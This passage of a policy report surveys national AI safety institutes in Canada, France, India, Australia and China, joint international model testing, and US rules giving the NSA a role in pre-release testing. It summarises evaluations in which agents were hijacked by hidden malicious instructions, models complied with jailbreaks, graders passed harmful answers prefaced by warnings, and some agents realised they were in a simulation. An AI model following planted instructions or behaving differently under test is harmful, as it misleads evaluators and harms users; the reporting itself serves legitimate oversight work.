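| March 2026 | Catalyst grants, second round | 8 | Just over C$1 million in total |

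That is 24 projects and about C$4.1 million, or 15 per cent of CIFAR's C$27 million, some sixteen months after the launch. The rest has to pay for running the programme and later rounds. This is a slow start for a five-year budget, though research funders often spend more in the later years.

The first Catalyst grants each support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*. One grant funds a project led by the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Others fund work on detecting foreign interference and on stopping models from memorising private information in their training data, the radio station CKOM reported.

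The two Solution Networks are larger and are meant to produce something people can use. One works on models that treat people worse if they speak certain dialects. The other is for courts, which increasingly have to decide whether a recording or photograph offered as evidence is real. Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks* lists the leaders, who come from four Ontario universities.

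Three of the four alignment projects went to people who already held CIFAR research chairs, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). The programme has so far drawn heavily on people CIFAR already knew, which is hard to avoid in a small field where CIFAR has funded the leading researchers for years.

Bei Jiang's alignment project at the University of Alberta is the most directly useful to an institute that tests models. Jiang wants to estimate the frequency of failures too rare for ordinary testing to find. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once, and far more to measure the rate accurately. Statisticians have long had methods for such problems in other fields, and Jiang argues that evaluators of language models use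 them too little. In one method, testers deliberately make failures more common, for example by choosing harder prompts, and then correct the estimate for how unusual those prompts are.

The other three are further from practical testing. Zhijing Jin of the University of Toronto is using game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents. Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to misbehave after release. Yonatan Kahn, a physicist at Toronto, will train models on simulated particle-physics data. Because Kahn knows the exact rules that generated the data, he can check whether a model has learned them or only imitated the results.

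### What Canada gave up in testing

None of this gives Canada a team that can start work when a developer offers three weeks of access to a new model. A professor with a one-year grant has already chosen a research question, teaches during term and may lack clearance to see classified material about weapons.

The grants are large enough to pay for testing itself. A typical successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, so C$100,000 would pay for more than 400 runs. But it would not pay for building the range, and researchers would still need a developer to agree to switch off a model's safeguards.

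The government's own stream could do more of this work, but it started with little money. C$23 million over five years is C$4.6 million a year, or very roughly £2.5 million. At AISI's top rate of pay, including pensions, that would pay for about 15 researchers and leave nothing for computing, contractors or the civil servants who run the institute.

Canadian researchers can evaluate models once they are public. In *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, Davidson (2026) highlights a Vector Institute study of the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's government-directed projects include joint testing with other countries and guidance for developers, users and the public, according to its web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Its first blog post, on what evaluators should publish about their tests, appeared in July 2026,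 twenty months after the institute launched.

This may still have been a reasonable choice. Another institute testing the same American models would probably have learned little that AISI didn't, and almost nobody else was paying for work on dialect bias or fake evidence in Canadian courts. The choice is a disadvantage when a Canadian minister quickly needs an answer about one company, as happened in early 2026.

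### A minister asks about OpenAI

OpenAI banned a user from ChatGPT over worrying conversations but did not tell the police, and the user later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In March 2026 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company promised a report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users, and Solomon said he would ask the Canadian institute to examine it and advise his office, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

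Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reported that, according to Solomon, the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" by 10 April. The institute was working on a report, and Solomon promised "we will get accountability".

The institute had to judge when a company should report a customer to the police. Unlike testing a model, this takes knowledge of privacy law, mental health and policing, in which model evaluators have no special expertise. CIFAR's social scientists and lawyers might have more, but their grants pay for research projects, not urgent reviews of a company's rules.

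The access also came from political pressure after a tragedy. Canada had no law requiring OpenAI to give the institute its procedures. At the institute's launch, the government described it as complementing several other measures, including the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. The institute can advise Solomon that OpenAI's rules are inadequate, but Solomon then has to persuade the company to change them.

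### Another C$50 million

In June 2026 the Canadian government promised the institute a further C$50 million. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) says the money will expand the institute's ability to track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". This is the government's clearest commitment to testing so far. The strategy doesn't say how many years the money covers, so the increase in the institute's annual budget could be large or modest.

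The same document allocates C$50 million to a programme that helps artists and other creators use AI. It also includes a plan for a Trusted AI Certification scheme for products and a promise to work with frontier companies on threats to national security. Its safety chapter announces new privacy and online safety laws, but no requirement that developers let the institute test their models.

Canada has also been willing to spend much more on safety research outside the institute. On 16 September Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to C$300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build a new kind of AI that is trustworthy by design. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Why are we talking about an existential threat from AI?* (2026), Solomon was asked that day whether AI posed an existential risk, and he cited the institute's funding as evidence that Canada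 was already acting. Fifteen months earlier, Bengio's project had received C$100,000 from CIFAR's programme. Ministers evidently preferred funding one well-known scientist's research to building a large public testing team.

Canada is relying on Britain for testing. The two governments renewed their partnership on 13 October, and the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes it as combining Canadian research with British expertise in evaluation. They will regularly share information on what frontier models can do, and "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. This is a sensible division of labour between a country with many AI researchers and one with a large testing team, but it means Canada also misses out on test results when AISI loses early access, as it did that September.

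### France joins four organisations without creating a fifth

France announced its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, ten days before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. The name is short for the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, but INESIA isn't a separate legal body. It is an arrangement between four public organisations:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, knows how to attack and defend computer systems.
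- Inria is the national research institute for computer science.
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory, has been evaluating AI systems such as speech recognition since 2008.
- PEReN is a small team of data scientists who help regulators examine online platforms.

The French institute is steered jointly by the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister and is ANSSI's parent body, and the Directorate General for Enterprise, which belongs to the economy ministry. Part of that ministry's job is to help French companies grow. The two offices will often agree, but they have different reasons for wanting a test, and a finding that embarrassed a French developer such as Mistral would create tension between them.

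France already had most of the necessary skills when INESIA began, including some that Canada lacks. LNE's engineers had experience testing products, and ANSSI had experience handling classified information. By the summer of 2025, INESIA was testing AI agents jointly with other institutes. Its work programme for 2026 and 2027 covers support for regulators, large-scale risks, and the performance and reliability of AI systems.

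A weakness of this design is that each of the four organisations has its own budget, management and responsibilities that predate INESIA. If ANSSI has to deal with a serious attack on French hospitals, it may need to recall the people it lends to AI testing. Ministers announced no separate budget for INESIA at its launch, so outsiders can't easily tell how much France spends on it or how many people work on it full time.

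France has less need than Canada to give its institute legal powers, because the EU AI Office oversees Mistral and every other developer that sells a general-purpose model in France. INESIA's members can supply technical expertise to the regulators who enforce European law, and can refer problems they find in testing to those regulators.

### India's hub and spokes

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, the day before the French launch. The institute uses what the government calls a hub-and-spoke model. The hub is in the IndiaAI Mission, the technology ministry's programme for developing AI, and the spokes are universities and other partners that do the research.

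The IndiaAI Mission allocates about 0.2 per cent of its budget to safety. When the cabinet approved the mission in March 2024, it set aside about ₹10,372 crore (then roughly $1.25 billion) over five years, mostly for computing power, start-ups and training. Of that, ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) was for "safe and trusted AI". Research costs less at Indian universities than in San Francisco, but this sum would still cover little frontier testing.

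The institute inherited work that the mission had begun. In 2024 the ministry chose eight projects on responsible AI, at institutions including the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur, Roorkee and Delhi. Their subjects included making a model forget particular data, reducing bias and auditing algorithms. Five more projects followed in late 2025. Teams at IIT Jodhpur, IIT Madras and elsewhere are building tools to detect deepfakes, and another project looks for gender bias in language models that advise farmers.

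These 13 projects were the main work India had to show when it hosted the next global AI summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. They suit a country where deepfake fraud is already common and where a farmer who asks a chatbot about her crops in Marathi faces problems that few people at a San Francisco developer will have tested for. But the institute had not published an evaluation of a frontier model before the summit, and the Indian government emphasized spreading the benefits of AI rather than testing for catastrophic risks.

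India may have the most to gain from building a testing team later. It has many software engineers, and it is one of the largest markets for every major chatbot, which should give it bargaining power when seeking access to models. A hub that mainly gives out grants would make little use of these advantages.

### Australia's adviser to regulators

Australia signed the Seoul statement in May 2024 and joined the International Network at its launch that November, but it didn't announce an institute until 25 November 2025. The institute was due to start work in early 2026 inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, with A$29.9 million in funding. If the government spreads that over four years, as is usual for Australian budget measures, the institute will have about A$7.5 million (less than £4 million) a year.

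The Australian institute monitors and tests new AI systems, shares what it learns and advises ministers and existing regulators. Its advice matters because the government is relying on existing laws to regulate AI. In 2024 the government proposed mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, but the National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped the idea of a separate set of rules.

If the institute finds that an AI system for reading X-rays misses more tumours in some groups of patients, Australia's medicines and devices regulator can act, because such software usually counts as a medical device. The online safety regulator could act on a chatbot that produces sexual images of children. Both regulators have legal powers and experienced lawyers, but probably few staff who can analyse how a language model works. Having the institute advise all regulators is cheaper than setting up a separate AI team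 in each.

Like the UK's regulation at the point of use, this does little about the misuse of general-purpose models. If the institute found that a new American model could help an amateur make a pathogen, it could warn the security agencies and the minister, but no product regulator would clearly be responsible for the model.

Australia's industry department has also signed a memorandum on AI safety with its Canadian counterpart. Neither country's institute could afford to copy AISI, so both have reason to share work.

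### China's association

China has an even looser counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese organisations launched in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association presents itself as China's equivalent of the other countries' institutes, but it is a government-backed network of existing bodies, not a government testing agency. It has mainly served as a contact in China for foreign researchers and officials. Some of its members do evaluate models, and China has many AI developers, so it could become a serious testing body if the government wanted one.

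### Speed, output and responsibility

| | Launch or announcement | Announced money | Early work | Who directs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years; C$50 million more in 2026 | First research grants after seven months | Innovation department; CIFAR runs its own programme |
| France | January 2025 | No separate budget at launch | Joint tests within about six months | Offices of the prime minister and the economy ministry |
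| India | January 2025 | ₹20.46 crore for the wider safety programme | Took over eight projects chosen in 2024 | Technology ministry |
| Australia | November 2025 | A$29.9 million | Due to start in early 2026 | Industry department |

France began testing fastest because two members of its institute, LNE and ANSSI, already did similar work. India could show research straight away, but only because it had funded the work before the institute existed. Canada's first grants came fourteen months after its budget, even though CIFAR was an experienced funder with researchers ready to apply. Using existing bodies saves a government from recruiting a team, but the government still has to agree contracts, write calls for proposals and wait for applications.

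What each government got also depended largely on the kind of body it started with. A research charity produced research projects, and a testing laboratory helped produce tests. Giving more money to a research funder is therefore unlikely to produce evaluations of frontier models, unless the grants pay for a permanent team. How Canada spends its second C$50 million will show whether its government has accepted this.

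Responsibility is harder to assign if one of these institutes achieves little. Solomon answers to the Canadian Parliament for the institute, but CIFAR chooses more than half of its research, and each professor answers for only one project. All 24 projects could succeed and Canada could still have nobody able to test a new model when a test was urgently needed. In France, four organisations could each reasonably claim that any work left undone was another's job. By contrast, when AISI let agents attack real people in July 2026, it was clear that AISI had to explain what had happened and fix it.

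## Joint testing between the institutes

Canada can rely on British testing only if its officials understand what the results mean. This is difficult because two competent teams can test the same model and get quite different scores. The International Network, a group of nine national institutes and the EU AI Office, has run three joint exercises to find out why.

### The network and its new name

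The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Germany and Italy had also been candidates because they signed the Seoul statement that May, but the US government announced in September that Kenya would take the last place. India, whose institute came later, is not a member.

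The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described themselves in their *Mission statement* (2024) as technical organisations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and reduce harm. They have since met about twice a year, usually alongside an AI summit or a research conference.

After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects the group's changing priorities and the need for measurement to keep pace with AI. The UK also became coordinator, which involves helping to shape the members' work. The announcement mentions no separate secretariat.

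That explains why the network added "measurement" to its name, but not why it dropped "safety". The British and American institutes had both dropped the word from their names earlier that year, and Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, treated the change as part of the same trend. The network's emphasis did shift, and by 2026 it was presenting evaluation largely as a way to build trust so that businesses and governments would adopt AI.

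### One model, three scores

| Results published | Led by | Models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | Maths, reading, 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan; UK for cybersecurity | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in the language tests | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking |
| July 2025 | Singapore; UK for cybersecurity | Four unnamed models | Agents handling fraud and private data in nine languages; hacking |

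In the first exercise, the three leading institutes ran a few well-known public tests on Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, a model with published weights. They wanted to practise working together, so it didn't matter that two of the tests were probably too easy to distinguish between the best models.

Teams from Singapore, the UK and the US tested the same model on a set of school maths problems. Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent, compared with 94.8 for the UK and 96.4 for the US, although all three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the teams shared their code and the model's answers, and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and different ways of extracting the final number. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2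 per cent, so about three-fifths of its original errors came from the test set-up.

The gap was wider on a reading test, where the US scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The teams had used different methods, and none had made a mistake. The American team let the model reason before answering and spent extra time refining the instructions, while the other two gave it only basic instructions. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do with skilled help, and the British score to what it does without much help.

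### Translation and automated marking

The second exercise tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages, from French to Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to break the safeguards. Singapore ran them all on two models using its Moonshot software. A third model marked the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the marks.

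Human graders judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. Both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

The automated marks differed from human marks on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. Often the automated marker accepted an answer because it began with a warning, even though the model then gave the harmful information. Relying on automated marks alone would have made such a model look safer than it was.

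Translation caused problems that better marking could not fix. Canada's team, which handled Cantonese, found that one prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. That copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a model that helped a Canadian user would have done nothing wrong. Machine translation also kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin. Small differences between languages mean little, because the main results came from a single run and most languages had only a few people checking the marks.

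### Agents are harder to compare

The network published its third exercise, on agents, when it met in Vancouver in July 2025. In the part that Singapore led, two models each attempted 156 tasks per language, using simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with a hidden malicious instruction, or made it easy to leak private information, such as a password in a list of draft posts.

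Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that one model behaved acceptably in an average of 46 per cent of tasks and the other in 23 per cent. These figures are much worse than the chatbot results, but a low score could mean that an agent was dangerous or just incompetent, because on some tasks an agent also failed if it couldn't use its tools. In English, roughly 30 per cent of the harmless tasks failed during execution. Some agents also realised that they were in a simulation.

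Automated marking was less reliable here as well. Two models marked the tasks. Depending on the language, one model's marks differed from people's on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. Deciding pass or fail by coin toss would give a different mark about half the time. The models generally did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The UK led the hacking part, in which AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on 119 tasks. They ran each task ten times and changed one setting at a time. The choice of test set mattered most. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, worsened one model's performance but not the other's, probably because the second had other settings that limited its choices. Two institutes can therefore report the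 same temperature but run different tests if those other settings differ.

The results also depended heavily on chance. On the easier of the two test sets, each model had about half the tasks that it solved in some attempts but not in others, so an institute that tried each task once could have recorded any of these as a success or a failure. Five attempts per task removed most of the uncertainty that ten did.

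Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely helped. In AISI's 2026 tests of newer models, however, larger token budgets did raise success rates. A common token budget agreed in 2025 would therefore have made later models look weaker than they were.

### From exercises to guidance

The network had published no fourth exercise by October 2026, but two of its members continued testing together. In June, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) reported a joint evaluation of agents that leak data during routine use, a problem they had noticed in the third exercise.

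The network as a whole turned to writing guidance. In February it published a list of points its members agreed on, such as stating a test's purpose and reporting uncertainty. The UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* shows that the members had not settled how much information evaluators should share. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under the network's new initials, NAAIMES, gave detailed advice for outside evaluators.

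Much of that advice addresses problems that arose in the exercises. Testers should check automated marks against human ones on a sample of answers. They should refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, because otherwise they may fit the prompts to the test. They should also name the company hosting the model, since hosts sometimes run compressed or badly configured versions that perform worse.

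The guidance leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person, and the interpretation of results. A government would need those parts most in order to act on another country's warning about hacking or weapons. AISI wrote that members would work on agents next.

### Who can repeat the tests?

An institute can take part in a joint exercise without being able to run one. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published reports to record what each member had done. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office each did so in one.

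Kenya and Canada have no recorded model runs. Kenya's researchers wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran the tasks and supplied the rules for marking them. Adan and colleagues point out that a report may leave out some of the work, and that the records can't show whether a country chose its role. Canada's case suggests that money doesn't fully explain why some countries have no recorded runs.

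An institute that translates and marks answers learns a lot about where a result might be wrong. But if Kenya doubted a finding about Kiswahili, it would probably have to ask Singapore to rerun the test.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the hacking tests used software from its centre. The country was still a member in 2026, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the February list in the US.

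### Britain and the United States

The closest partnership, between the UK and US institutes, predates the network. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff and share research and access to models, according to UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. The institutes jointly tested two models before release and published their evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December.

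The institutes ran separate, complementary tests, then combined the results in one report. The American team tested o1 on 40 public hacking challenges. The model solved 45 per cent of them, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model the team tested. Dividing the work saved time but meant that neither team simply repeated the other's measurements.

In April 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published joint advice on reading the records of AI tests, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). In July they evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in the days between its launch and the planned release of its weights. Their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covers only hacking.

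TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's older simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, it produced no full exploits in a separate set of 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws, while the leading American models produced 20.

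This joint test was useful but politically easy, because the model was already public and neither government had to protect the company that made it. AISI's list of publications includes no joint report with its American counterpart on an unreleased model after o1. The two institutes may still have compared results privately, since both tested GPT-5 before its release in 2025.

### Could one country rely on another's result?

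An institute can rely more easily on another's report that a model succeeded at a task than on a report that it failed. If AISI finds that a model can take over a well-defended network, Japanese officials would mainly need to know that the network was realistic and that the model hadn't cheated, and they could check both from the transcripts. If AISI finds that the model can't, the cause may be the way the test was run. In the exercises, a tight limit on answer length, basic instructions or a single attempt could make a model look less capable, even in tests much simpler than a network attack.

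Findings about safeguards apply less well in other countries, because safeguards work better in some languages than in others and what counts as a harmful answer depends partly on local law. A government could use another country's result on hacking ability as a starting point, but it should test safeguards in its own languages.

In the first exercise, the teams resolved their differences by sharing all their code, settings and model answers, which they could do because the model and the questions were public. But a weapons-related test may use classified questions that an institute can't share widely. The developer may also have given the institute access to the model on condition that it keep the model's details secret. A partner institute may then get only a summary, which it can't check.

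National interests also make it harder for the institutes to be candid. Network members include the home governments of Google, Mistral and Kakao, and the reports on the second and third exercises don't disclose which model got which score. Leaving this out may have made cooperation easier, but it means a hospital in Nairobi can't use the results to choose a model that is safer in Kiswahili. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI, its closest testing partner.

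A small group of allies could get around some of this by letting each other's security-cleared staff watch a test and read the full records on site. The 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States already provides for exchanging staff. Most other members have good reason to act quickly on a foreign institute's warning, but only weak evidence that a model is safe if that institute finds no danger.

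## Ties to intelligence and defence agencies

Tests involving weapons are the hardest for institutes to share because much of the knowledge behind them belongs to defence and intelligence agencies. Chemists in defence laboratories know best where amateurs usually fail when making a nerve agent, and a list of those steps would be useful to a terrorist. Intelligence agencies also know about some unpublished software flaws that hostile states are exploiting, so a hacking test built only from public reports may lag behind real attacks.

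Classified test questions require secure computers as well as cleared staff, so testers cannot enter them into a developer's ordinary service. The developer can install the model on a system approved for classified material, or the testers can write unclassified substitutes that they think are about as hard. Substitutes are easier to share with allies, but only someone with clearance can judge how well they match the classified questions.

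### What AISI and the British agencies give each other

British security officials were involved before AISI opened. In September 2023 the Taskforce's advisory board included Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) supplies early access to models, along with engineers who know how to get the most out of them. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, knows how real intruders behave and has helped AISI with both Zero Energy and its tighter test procedures. For chemical and biological risks, AISI can turn to the Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), whose Porton Down site has worked on chemical weapons and defences against them since the First World War. In February 2025, when AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, ministers announced that it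 would assess frontier models with Dstl.

GCHQ could in principle do all of this itself, but it recruits only British citizens, while AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs. Developers may also be more willing to share an unreleased model with AISI than with an agency whose work includes hacking. That willingness depends on companies trusting AISI not to pass on more than they agreed to, and the government has said little publicly about what AISI passes to GCHQ.

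The links also reduce what the public can find out. The Freedom of Information Act exempts information that came from GCHQ or relates to it from disclosure, even if another department holds it. AISI must still answer requests about its other work, but a journalist who asked what the NCSC thought of a hacking test would probably get nothing.

### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the United States set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the US institute. Its first members came from the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the National Institutes of Health, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. They included the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, and ten of the energy department's national laboratories. The members were to work together on developing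 tests, assessing risks and red-teaming, on subjects from nuclear security to conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

TRAINS let a small institute draw on experts it could not have hired, but the taskforce's chair could not make the NSA share anything. President Biden had already divided the testing in a memorandum of October 2024. He made the institute the main contact for companies, and directed the NSA to develop classified tests of hacking ability and the energy department to develop classified tests of nuclear risks. The split between open testing at Commerce and secret testing elsewhere therefore predates the second Trump administration.

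The centre's May 2026 agreements allow it to test in classified settings. But NIST describes the centre's lead role as covering "unclassified evaluations" and says the centre coordinates with the intelligence agencies on methods and assessments.

### Testing Chinese models

The centre has published most freely about Chinese models, which it can often download without the developers' permission. Its first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all the benchmarks, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.

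In security tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 was 12 times as likely as the American models to be hijacked by malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, and its hijacked agents carried out phishing, ran malware and stole data in simulation, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests in the jailbreaking tests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

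The hijacking result is useful to any company choosing a model for an agent that reads company email. The jailbreaking result matters less for deliberate misuse, because people who run an open model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway, as NIST (2026) noted in a later evaluation.

Other parts of the evaluation look more like trade promotion. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists cost and adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, although neither is a security risk. One American model was 35 per cent cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best for comparable performance, but that result depends on which American model is chosen. DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, but a test for those narratives can't reveal a slant towards any other government. Commerce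 Secretary Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The centre's job includes promoting American technology, so outsiders have good reason to check its choice of tests, though none of this makes the measurements wrong.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more even-handed. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when it came out in June. The model's overall ability was about the same as that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and it was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI called its safeguards "mixed", though possibly more resistant to hijacking and jailbreaking than those of other Chinese open models it had tested. AISI separately estimated the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months, and the agreement makes both estimates more credible.

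### Executive Order 14409

In spring 2026 the American government had not settled who should test models that were good at hacking. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that in April the NSA and the centre had access to Claude Mythos Preview, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, did not. In May the Washington Post reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over testing, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, argued that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to lack early access but that Commerce should also have a role.

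President Trump's order of 2 June gave the NSA the central role. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". They had 60 days to do so.
2. The director of the NSA makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials.
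3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure such as hospitals and banks.

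In the second step, "such a determination" could mean either setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model meets it. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the director decides which systems meet the threshold.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe them as coming before public release. If a developer wants to share a model with banks on 31 March, the government can have it from 1 March, and the public might not get it until May. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump refused to sign that version hours before the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

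Developers can decline to take part, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. But Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, pointed out that a company can't refuse the label. The NSA can label a model using a benchmark that the developer can't see or contest. The government shares its assessments only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that the NSA considers its model dangerous without learning why.

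The order does not specify what happens if the 30 days run out before the testers finish, or if the developer rejects their findings. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that developers could then release the model, but might face legal and financial retaliation. It also questions whether the agencies have enough expertise, since CISA had lost a third of its staff and the Treasury's expertise is mainly in threats to banks. The Congressional Research Service adds that the order relies on existing budgets and that a government store of sensitive details about models could attract hackers.

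### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but did not release it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

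Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that it was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed the uncertainties, including which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI had just gone 17 days without early access because of the second question.

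The framework reportedly applies only to closed models. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) suggests that the exemption for open models was meant to help the United States compete with China. That fits National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross's call that month for American open-source AI to become a leading choice worldwide, which Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported.

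The exemption for open models is hard to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so testing before release is more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. The practical argument for the exemption is that open models have been several months behind closed ones in hacking ability, so the government will usually have tested a similar closed model first. That argument holds only while the gap lasts, and officials can't learn from tests of a closed model what a particular open model can do once someone has retrained it.

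Smaller developers had a different complaint. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics feared the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A start-up outside the meetings can't tell whether the scheme might cover its next model or whether joining would delay that model. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not know the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies the government had invited.

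### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

The order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury, CISA and the defence department run it with companies that volunteer, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The programme uses frontier models to look for flaws, checks that they are real and decides which to fix first. This could save much duplicated work, because companies scanning the same free software often find the same flaw. The clearinghouse had begun taking in reports by the launch, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

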